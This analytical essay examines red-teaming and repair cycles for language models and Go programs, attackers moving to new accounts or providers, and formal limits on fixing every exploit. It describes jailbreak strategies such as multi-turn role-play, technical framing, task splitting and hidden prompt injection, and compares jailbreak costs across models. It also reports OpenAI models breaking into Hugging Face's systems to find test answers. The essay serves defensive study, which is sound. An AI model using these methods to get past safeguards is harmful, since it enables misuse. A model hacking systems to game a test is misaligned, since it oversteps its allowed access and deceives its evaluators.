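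Microsoft ran a similar cycle two years earlier, with people doing much of the testing. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft's red team attacked candidate versions of the Phi-3 models, and the training team then retrained the models with new data on the weaknesses. After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of the red team's prompts. The paper compares only the start and end of the process, so the figure doesn't show whether later rounds found different failures from earlier ones. The red team's findings had also shaped the training, so the result is closer to a retest of known attacks than to a test against new ones.

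The next models in the series suggest that such repairs hold up well but may not cover attacks spread over several turns. Testers who spoke Chinese, Spanish, Dutch or English attacked Phi-3.5-MoE by hand. It usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but multi-turn role-play produced violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages. Microsoft's testers had already tried multi-turn attacks on Phi-3, so they knew about this kind of attack. But Phi-3.5-MoE is a different model, so the result can't show that the weakness survived the earlier repairs.

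According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the red team found that attack strings optimised on Phi-3-medium did not work on Phi-4. The team also found several other risky behaviours, which led to more rounds of training. Strings optimised on Phi-4 itself might work better than those taken from an older model.

### Retraining the attacker after each repair

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) let the attacker learn from the repaired model before attacking it again. Their target was a model hardened with Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke in every test case. The attacker was an open-weight reasoning model that started with strategies GPT-4o had extracted from ten papers on jailbreaks.

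The attacker analysed why its attempts had failed, then revised the strategy or proposed another. The researchers then trained it on its successes. To repair the target, they trained it on the successful prompts paired with refusals, along with 20,000 ordinary chats to keep it useful. Each repair started from the original target, because repeatedly training a repaired model can make it forget earlier repairs.

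| Attacker | Original target | After the first repair | After the second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 55% | not run | not run |
| Trained against the original target | 73% | 4% | not run |
| Retrained against the first repair | not run | 9% | 7% |
| An outside method, Simple Adaptive Attack | 100% | 96% | 38% |

The first three rows give the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The first repair cut this rate from 73% to 4% against the attacker that had prompted the repair. Retraining the attacker raised the rate to 9%, which is only five more requests out of 100 and still far below the original 73%.

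Wang and colleagues present the final 7% as the result of the whole process, but nobody had retrained the attacker against the second repair, so the right comparison is with the 4% after the first repair. The second repair lowered the retrained attacker's rate by only two requests out of 100, which could easily be chance.

The last row is a reason to be cautious about all the others. After the first repair, the model stopped the trained attacker on 96% of requests, but an outside method that had played no part in the training still succeeded 96% of the time. The outside attack's figures probably overstate how much harmful help the model gave, because they come from a rule-based scorer, and a language-model judge rated most of the same attacks on the original target as failures. Even so, the results show that two attackers can give opposite impressions of the same repair.

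The choice of attacker mattered just as much before any repair. Even after training, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model used as the attacker succeeded on only 8% of requests. A team with only that attacker would have thought the original target about as safe as Wang and colleagues' final version.

The kinds of successful attack changed between rounds. Fictional scenarios and role-play were the most common strategy at first, making up about 25% of successful attacks, but fell to under 5% after the first fix. Neutral technical language, such as discussing chemical structures without mentioning their use, then became the most common strategy at about 24%, followed by indirect and hypothetical questions at 22%.

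These are shares of a much smaller total. In the first round, technical and academic framing made up about 20% of successes at a 73% success rate, or roughly 15 successes per 100 requests. In the second round, technical attacks made up 24% of successes at a 9% success rate, or about 2 per 100. The comparison is crude because the shares and rates come from different sets of requests and the categories don't match exactly. But it suggests that technical attacks became the most common successful kind even though they succeeded much less often. The model did fail in a different way after the repair, mainly because the repair reduced successful role-play attacks even more than technical ones.

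Some evidence also suggests that the repair didn't create the weaknesses behind these later attacks. Wang and colleagues tried the attacker from each stage on another hardened model, which had received none of the repairs. The attacker's success rate there rose from 39% before training to 57% after the first round and 60% after the second. What it learned from the repaired model worked at least as well on a model without the repair, as we would expect if the weaknesses existed before the repair and were common to many models. Testing the attacker on the original target, before its repair, would have been more direct.

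### Using repairs to drive the search

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) instead repaired their target to stop an automated attacker from repeating itself. The attacker learned from a classifier that scored how harmful the target's replies were. Even the best earlier method, though designed to produce varied prompts, kept rewording a request to locate someone's home address.

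Yun and colleagues periodically trained the target to refuse the prompts found so far, so that those prompts no longer earned a high score. They also reset the attacker to its original state, since it might otherwise have kept producing similar prompts. The reset attacker then had to find different ones. The variety of prompts increased for about five rounds and then levelled off, and the prompts covered subjects such as violence and hate as well as privacy.

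The researchers then trained one copy of the target on prompts from the earlier method and another on prompts from Active Attacks, and attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. The Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the earlier method's prompts 0.07%. These figures come from different attackers facing different targets, so the relative gain of more than 400 times that the paper reports does not mean any single attacker became 400 times as successful. The results do show that a fix built on a narrow set of attacks can look nearly complete when tested with the method that produced them and still let through almost a third of another method's attempts.

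Prompts that Yun and colleagues found with the help of their repairs therefore also worked on a copy without those repairs. This again suggests that the weaknesses existed before the repairs, and that the attacker reached them only after it could no longer exploit the easier ones.

The repairs made the attacker move to other subjects because Yun and colleagues designed it to keep searching, so the result isn't evidence that repairs would also redirect real attackers. A person who wanted one stranger's address would have little reason to switch to hate speech after a refusal.

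The final repair, trained on prompts from every round, blocked an average of 99.7% of attacks across four targets, compared with 91.0% for the earlier method and 39.6% with no repair. The attacks came from several methods, so the test was broader than one that reuses a single attacker. But none of the attackers had trained against the finished version, so the 99.7% has the same limitation as Wang and colleagues' 7%.

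### Nine rounds of repair in Go

The longest series of repairs comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that reliably beats KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, and KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. One author learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack works even though Go should be an easier setting in which to secure a system, because the rules limit what an attacker can do, every game has a clear winner, and the best programs play far better than people.

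KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions based on the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the repaired version from December 2023. The original attacker never beat it. After the researchers trained the attacker further against the repaired version, it won 92% of games. The extra training took 8% as much computing power as the defence, and the attacker's strategy changed only slightly.

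KataGo is harder to beat when it searches further ahead before each move, so win rates depend on how much searching it may do.

| KataGo version | Ring attacker | Attacker's win rate | Search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Adapted to this version | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Adapted to this version | 65% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | Adapted to this version | 56% | 65,536 |

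The table shows that the same general attack kept recurring, even after the developer added examples of the latest variant to KataGo's training games in February 2024. It can't show whether KataGo was becoming more secure from one version to the next, because the attackers had different amounts of training.

Tseng and colleagues then ran a more intensive loop of their own. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. With enough search, each version won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, and usually beat all the earlier attackers too. But the attacker from the ninth round won 42% of its games against the final version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.

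A new attacker was then trained from an early stage of the original attacker, without ever playing against the intermediate versions of KataGo. It also used a ring, and it won 81% of games against the final version at 512 search steps. Its training took less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo's. The final version was still harder to attack than the unrepaired one when it had time to search, but tests against only the first eight attackers would have made the problem look nearly solved.

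The experiments also tested whether later attacks exploited an old weakness or a new one. The attacker from the ninth round could beat every earlier version of KataGo, including the one from before the first round. The later rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a human player would find them all about equally easy to deal with. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning what makes them all dangerous. These results are strong evidence that the repairs left most of an old weakness in place.

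One attacker instead led the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no benefit, and used a rule against repeating earlier positions to stop KataGo from taking a stone back. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 search steps, but did less well when KataGo searched further. Of these results, it is the best candidate for a weakness created by a repair. But the researchers had started this attacker from an early stage of training to encourage exploration, and that alone could explain why it found a different attack. The repair would be a likelier cause if the gift attack failed against the 2022 version even after adaptation.

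Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network to test whether KataGo's design was to blame. Ring attacks beat that program too. They suspect the training method, in which a program plays against copies of itself and so rarely meets an opponent that would exploit its weaknesses. If they are right, training on more examples of rings doesn't fix the underlying problem.

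The KataGo results are limited evidence about chatbots. The attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked and play huge numbers of practice games, whereas a chatbot company that noticed such probing could close the attacker's account. On the other hand, a chatbot accepts any text, and people often disagree about which answers count as failures. That makes the problem messier, and it would be surprising if fixes generalised better merely for that reason.

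### Switching from programs to people

A defence that no one has changed can still fail against a new kind of attacker. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to attack four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B. One used Circuit Breakers, the defence that Wang and colleagues later took as their starting point. The designers had mostly tested these defences with automated attacks that send a single message.

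The red-teamers worked through 240 harmful requests in a chat window, with up to three people trying each request for 30 minutes apiece. On one defence, Cygnet, they succeeded with 70.4% of the requests, although its designers had reported 0% for automated attacks. On the other three, their success rate was about 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

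About 92% of the successful conversations needed more than one message. One tactic was to ask a series of questions that each looked harmless but together added up to a harmful request. Li and colleagues point out that developers often train refusals on short exchanges, so a model may have had no training in refusing a request six messages into a friendly conversation.

These results are best explained by a weakness the models already had, which the earlier tests did not look for. They don't show attackers moving from single messages to conversations, because nobody fixed the models between the two kinds of test.

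Li and colleagues also warn against comparing the two sets of success rates directly. The people had several turns and a time limit, while the programs had one turn and a computing limit, and some of the programs could use the model's parameters. Part of the gap may come from the extra turns rather than human skill. The cause matters less to a developer than the result, because ordinary chatbot users also get several turns.

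### Can a repair weaken a system against other attacks?

An image classifier can fail in a different way after a fix. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that training a classifier on images deliberately altered in one way sometimes left it more vulnerable to other kinds of alteration. Classifiers trained on several kinds at once were less robust to each kind than classifiers trained on that kind alone.

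They also proved that such a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical model. To see why, suppose an image contains one strong clue to its subject and thousands of faint ones. An attacker who may change every pixel slightly can reverse all the faint clues, so training against this attacker teaches the classifier to rely on the strong one. A second attacker, who may change a few pixels by any amount, can then reverse the strong clue. A classifier that relied on the faint clues would resist the second attacker but not the first.

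In a language model, the equivalent would be if a repair against role-play attacks made cipher attacks work better. None of the experiments described here clearly shows this. Wang and colleagues ran eleven other attacks on their target before and after the repairs, including a cipher, a coding trick and several automated methods. Only the cipher attack's success rate rose, from 0% to 0.5% after the first repair, and it returned to 0% after the second. Most of the other rates fell or were already at zero. This is mild evidence, from one small model, against a large trade-off between these attacks.

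Li and colleagues found that Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than Circuit Breakers did, but that people broke Cygnet more often. Cygnet's training may have weakened the model against people, but this comparison doesn't establish that because the two are separate defences. To test it, the researchers would have needed the same people to attack the model without that training.

Yun and colleagues took prompts found by attacking one small model and used them to train nine others. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model blocked 62% of attacks after training on prompts from the best earlier method, and 76% after training on prompts from a much cruder one. The first set of prompts was stronger but narrower, and training on it may have done some damage or may just have helped less. The comparison can't show which, because it doesn't include the larger models before training. The more varied prompts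 from Active Attacks brought all nine models above 97%, so if narrow training does cause harm, broader training may avoid it.

There is better evidence that repairs can make a model less useful. Wang and colleagues report almost no change in the target's average score on general tests. However, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75% to 68% and its score for following instructions fell from 60% to 54%, while one of two coding scores rose from 29% to 43%.

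Over-refusal is the more familiar side effect of a fix. Liang and colleagues argue that removing the last few failures from their repaired model would make it too cautious, and one of their tests supports this. When they left out the training examples meant to prevent over-refusal, the share of safe answers on StrongReject rose from 97% to 99%, but the share of harmless prompts the model refused rose from 10% to 19%.

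## Do blocked attackers move to other accounts, entry points or providers?

In the experiments on repaired models, the attacker had to keep attacking the same system. Real attackers can also open another account, find a different way into the model, divide the job into pieces, or take it to another company's model. Companies' threat reports describe attackers doing most of these things, but it is much harder to tell from the reports whether a particular fix caused them to do so.

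### New accounts after a ban

Opening a new account is the easiest move, because the attacker keeps the same model and the same exploit. The best-documented case involves distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

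The companies got access from proxy services, which resell AI models through large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The totals work out to roughly 700 exchanges per account, so many of them may not have stood out by volume.

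A ban therefore cost these attackers little more than the price of a replacement account. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the kinds that fraudsters exploited most. That should make replacements more expensive, unless the proxy services register for other kinds of account. Anthropic's announcement has no before-and-after count to show which happened.

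Anthropic could see its own customers' network addresses, payment details and request data, and some industry partners told it they had seen the same actors on their platforms. It could count only the accounts it detected, and outsiders can't check how it linked those accounts to the three companies, which are its competitors.

Other attackers prepare for bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes tools that register accounts automatically, use up each free trial and move on to the next account. It also examines PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and carries out the taps Gemini suggests. Its operators can replace its Gemini access key remotely, so banning one key may not stop it. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) reports that attackers also steal access to paid AI services.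 A stolen account is especially useful because its real owner may already have passed the identity checks.

People can also get around country blocks. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of accounts, probably from China, that used VPNs (services that hide a user's location) to reach ChatGPT and write posts against American data centres.

These cases are a biased sample because attackers appear in threat reports after getting round a control and then getting caught. The reports leave out attackers who gave up after the first ban and those who moved to a rival provider and stayed there. OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. If the scammers never came back, OpenAI would have no direct way to tell whether they had stopped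 using AI or switched to another chatbot.

### Other ways into the same model

An attacker can also reach the same model through a different channel, such as a reseller. The proxy networks Anthropic describes spread traffic across its own service and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude, so losing access to one would not have cut them off from the others.

Fine-tuning is another entry point. A customer with fine-tuning access might train the model to stop refusing instead of looking for a jailbreak. The developer can inspect the training data and restrict who gets this access.

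Files and connected tools bring in text that the user didn't type. Timm and colleagues note that models sometimes treat a tool's output as more authoritative than the user's words. In a public contest in 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models acting as agents, and 3.4% of the attacks succeeded. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that attacks hidden in outside material, such as web pages, PDFs and emails, worked 27.1% of the time, against 5.7% for direct attacks. Both rates are higher than the overall 3.4%, so they must have been calculated differently, but the gap between them suggests that attacks got through much more easily in outside material.

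Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a later contest on attacks hidden in emails, documents and code repositories. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. The two contests differed too much for these rates to show that this entry point has become safer.

Most of these attacks try to hijack another person's agent, for instance to steal data it can read, so they don't show that someone blocked in the chat window can get the same answer by uploading a document. Planting commands in a stranger's inbox would be no use to a fraudster who wants help writing malware. The contestants attacked through outside material because the organisers asked them to, so the results don't show how often real attackers turn to it after a block.

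### Splitting a task

People can split some harmful tasks across several accounts so that each request looks like ordinary work. Similarly, a reader who wants to know the murderer in a detective novel could ask the publisher's chatbot where each suspect was at midnight, using a different account for each question. No single answer would reveal the murderer, but the answers together might.

In the distillation campaigns, the purpose of the prompts became clear only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One example Anthropic gives tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, and thousands of honest customers might write something similar. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time would have no reason to block such prompts, so Anthropic built tools to detect coordination between accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting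 malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes looking at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

This works less well when an attacker divides a task between companies, because each company sees only its own part. Anthropic says it now passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing them should help most when an attacker uses the same network addresses or payment details with every company.

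However, an attacker who splits a task has to know how to break it into harmless-looking parts and combine the results, which may take much of the expertise they hoped to get from the model. Anthropic's evidence comes from AI companies with skilled engineers, but a novice who wants a complete set of instructions may not know which questions to ask.

### How much an attacker could save by switching provider

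Switching to another company's model makes sense for a blocked attacker if its safeguards are weaker and its answers are still good enough. FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 measured the first condition, the strength of safeguards. Timm and colleagues built attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. The components were 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as personas, 17 ways to transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 follow-up messages. They allow more than 100 million combinations, so the team tested 1,000 random ones and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

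Each attack went through up to three rounds of testing. In the first, it had to get the model to answer at least half of eight harmful requests in one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). In the second, it had to do the same for half of 24 new requests in that domain. The remaining attacks were tested on the full set of 72, and those that got answers to at least three quarters counted as universal jailbreaks.

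| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5. The figures for the last two models are statistical lower bounds, because failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that none exists. If 3 in every 1,000 random attacks worked on Fable 5, a search of 1,000 would still find none of them about 5% of the time.

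The same company can also protect one subject much better than another. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better protected in the other four domains. It was cheapest to attack in cyber, at $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results.

On these numbers, an attacker who needed a universal jailbreak could save more than $14,000 by choosing Grok 4.5 over Fable 5. This assumes the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit and uses only fixed attacks, since the tests left out methods that adapt to the model's replies. It also assumes that Grok's answers would be good enough for the attacker's purpose. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

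The leaderboard shows that attackers would often benefit from switching models. According to the announcement, an attacker refused by one model will probably try several. This is plausible, but FAR.AI tested models and did not observe any attackers. The announcement also mentions that the attacker might instead give up, settle for something less serious, or act conspicuously enough for security staff to notice.

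Attackers who switch to another model may be able to reuse some of their attacks. Zou (2025) reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks in Gray Swan's public contests also worked on other models.

### What companies have seen of switching

In mid-October 2025, a Chinese law enforcement official asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). ChatGPT refused. CyberScoop reports that the same user returned weeks later with prompts indicating that the operation had gone ahead.

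According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), the company found out because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". The reports suggested that the campaign had started without help from OpenAI's model, and that the wider effort used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

This is the closest case to displacement in the threat reports discussed here, because a user was refused and then pursued the same goal by other means. But the effort employed at least hundreds of staff and had carried out many earlier operations, so its staff may have written the plan themselves or been using the local models all along. OpenAI couldn't see what anyone typed into other models, and it learned what had happened only because the user returned to ChatGPT for help with editing.

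OpenAI also had only a partial view of a Russian operation it disrupted in October 2026. The operators ran a front "think tank" in Latin America and mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make the campaign's content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). People or another company's model may have written it. Either way, OpenAI's records of what it blocked would be a poor guide to what the operators could do.

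Google, by contrast, found an exploit that criminals planned to use against many organisations at once, but could not see the conversation that produced it. Its researchers were highly confident that the criminals had used AI, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They did not believe the model was Gemini. The case shows that the criminals got help from another model, but not that Gemini or any other model had refused them first.

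Several companies have reported distillation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around the company's access restrictions. Anthropic also named DeepSeek in its report. SecurityBrief's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) reports that Google has seen more attempts to copy its models through ordinary paid access. Blocks at one company may have pushed these attackers to the others, but it's at least as likely that they wanted answers from every strong model and collected them at the same time.

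The clearest case of switching models after a block involved a defender. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to a test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading US models, was blocked by their safeguards, and instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both the order of events and the reason for the switch are public. Criminals rarely explain their choice of software, so their switches are harder to identify, even if they are just as common.

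### Open-weight models as substitutes

An attacker who moves to an open-weight model no longer has to worry about bans or fixes. How much capability they lose depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyberattacks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

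AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, in two ways. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding or exploiting a single flaw, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps across about 20 machines that AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that simulation as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer simulations than narrow tasks.

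Safeguards barely hindered AISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of a network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The four-to-seven-month gap may not last. It compares open-weight models with closed ones released up to February 2026, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In a later joint test by AISI and the US government's testing centre, Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models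 by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

### Choosing a weaker victim

An attacker who wants to hijack an agent can't choose which model it runs on, because the agent's owner has already chosen it. If the attack fails, the attacker has to look for a different victim.

The AI models that blocked attackers might turn to differ widely in their resistance to prompt injection, according to Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant. Attackers compromised it within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

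If attackers can find out which companies use the weaker models, better protection for one company's agents could send attackers to another company. The tracker doesn't count real attacks, so it can't show whether this happens. It also doesn't rank how well models refuse harmful requests from their own users. An older Gemini model was among the two weakest on FAR.AI's leaderboard. A newer version may be better protected, but resisting hidden commands is also a different skill from refusing a harmful request.

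### When a weaker model is good enough

If a substitute can do the whole job, a block only delays an attacker for as long as it takes to switch. An influence operation doesn't need the best model available to write insulting posts about a politician, so it loses almost nothing when ChatGPT refuses. Similarly, weaker models found the flaws in the Amazon report as well as Fable 5 did.

Differences in reliability that an attacker would barely notice on a single step compound over a long task. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 99% of the time will finish the attack in about 72% of runs, while one that completes each step 95% of the time will finish in only 19%. This may partly explain why GLM-5.2 trailed further in the network simulation than on the narrow tasks, although AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill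 or because they struggled to keep a long plan going.

The example exaggerates the advantage, because a real attacker can retry a failed step or do it by hand. But retries take time and may alert the victim, and doing a step by hand requires skill. So a block can stop a novice but only slow down an expert, even when both switch to the same substitute.

Some attackers have no good substitute for the model they target, which may explain why the distillers behaved so differently from the propagandists. A company that wants to copy Claude's coding ability has little use for answers from a weaker model, so it pays for thousands of replacement accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. No fix had forced that move, but it shows how quickly a well-organised attacker can change targets when there is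 something to gain.

A block also becomes less useful over time. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the strongest models, an ability that a developer withholds today will be available without safeguards within months. AISI regards that gap as time for defenders with access to the strongest models to find and repair their own weaknesses. On that view, a block can be worthwhile even if every blocked attacker eventually finds a substitute.

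### Measuring movement against a control

None of the threat reports and tests described here measures movement between channels against a comparison group. The threat reports follow particular attackers but don't show what those attackers would have done without the block. FAR.AI, AISI and Gray Swan compare models under controlled conditions, but attackers in their tests aren't free to choose where to attack. Together, the reports and tests show that alternatives exist and that some determined groups use them. They can't show what share of blocked attackers carry on somewhere else, which is the number that matters most for judging a fix.

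A developer could measure displacement within its own service by introducing a new chat filter for a random half of its accounts, then counting suspicious uploads, tool requests and new registrations linked to each half. A larger rise in the filtered half would be good evidence of displacement. People with accounts in both halves would blur the comparison, and the count would miss anyone who left the service. Several companies would have to match their records to follow those who went to a rival.

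## Can repeated finding and fixing run out of exploits?

If testers found every exploit in a system and the developer fixed them all, attackers would have no exploits left to move to in that system. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) work out when this would happen, which depends mainly on whether the set of possible attacks stays the same and whether testing can reach all of it.

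### When the attacks run out

The model divides testing into rounds. An attack can be a single prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt combined with particular documents and tools. There are N possible attacks, and the basic result rests on three assumptions:

- In every round, testers have at least some minimum chance, ε, of finding each attack that still works.
- The developer fixes every attack they find before the next round.
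- No later change undoes a fix.

The chance that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t.

Any one attack has at most a 1 − ε chance of escaping discovery in a given round, so its chance of surviving t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most N(1 − ε)^t. This bound shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, because 1 − ε is less than 1 and N doesn't change. The attacks don't have to be independent, and testers can change where they look, as long as every open attack keeps its minimum chance of discovery.

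With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the chance that any remains falls below 1% after 1,146 rounds. With a million attacks, it takes only 1,833 rounds.

That second figure is misleading, though, because a 1% chance of finding each of a million attacks means finding 10,000 on average in the first round. If a team finds only one attack per round, ε can be no higher than one in a million, and the wait becomes enormous. There are also far more than a million possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different messages of 1,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many harmful ones to fix individually.

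### Fixing a family of attacks at once

The outlook is much better if one fix can stop many related attacks. Suppose there are 100 equally likely attacks, and each round tests one at random. At first, every test finds something new. When only k attacks remain open, a test finds one of them with probability k/100, so the average wait is 100/k rounds. Adding up these waits gives:

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 rounds

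The first 50 attacks take about 69 rounds to find, while the last one alone takes 100. A developer could therefore be finding new attacks very rarely and still have several left.

Suppose the attacks fall into ten equal families, and fixing any member closes its whole family. The same calculation gives an average of 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 rounds. If each fix had only a 50% chance of closing the family, the average would double to about 59 rounds, provided failed fixes didn't undo earlier ones.

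The saving depends on testers reaching every family reasonably often. If nine families each had about a 10% chance of discovery per round and the tenth had 0.1%, testers would need 1,000 rounds on average to find the tenth. That family could also be the largest, since the number of attacks in a family doesn't determine how often testers try them.

Experiments suggest that some fixes generalise to variants of an attack, but they don't show how to group attacks into the families this calculation needs. The Go program KataGo learned to resist particular rings of stones but still lost to others that a human player would have put in the same family.

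### When new attacks keep arriving

The discussion so far applies to a set of possible attacks that doesn't change. In practice, developers let models read longer conversations and use new tools, which makes new attacks possible. For example, many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants, so it requires a model that accepts long prompts.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that if each attack has some lasting chance of discovery once it becomes possible, the developer will eventually fix it. But there may never be a time when no attack works. If there are infinitely many attacks, and the developer fixes attack 1 in the first round, attack 2 in the second, and so on, then every attack eventually stops working, but an attacker always has another one to use. After round 1,000, for example, attack 1,001 still works.

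The number of open attacks doesn't have to keep growing. If two new attacks appear each round and testers have a 10% chance of finding each open one, the number levels off at about 20, where testers find two per round on average. Doubling that chance would cut the number to about ten. Continued testing can therefore keep a system much safer than it would otherwise be, even if it never eliminates every attack.

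### Is a complete set of guardrails impossible?

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text. The statement must therefore be true of some forbidden prompts.

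A program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until a checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, then output that prompt. The program has to contain n, but even a million takes only 20 bits to write down, so for large n the program is shorter than n bits. If it output a prompt, a short program would have produced that prompt, and the statement would be false for it. A reliable checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement for any prompt, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

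The proof establishes a limit on what a checker can prove about the length of programs, but a filter can block a bomb-making request without knowing how short a program could output it. The proof therefore doesn't support Vassilev's further conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A filter that blocked every message would stop all adversarial prompts, although it would also make the chatbot useless.

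Impossibility results are more convincing when they require a guardrail to allow harmless requests too. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that no guardrail deciding whether to run an agent's program can block every dangerous program while allowing every safe one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample and does something dangerous if it finds one. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

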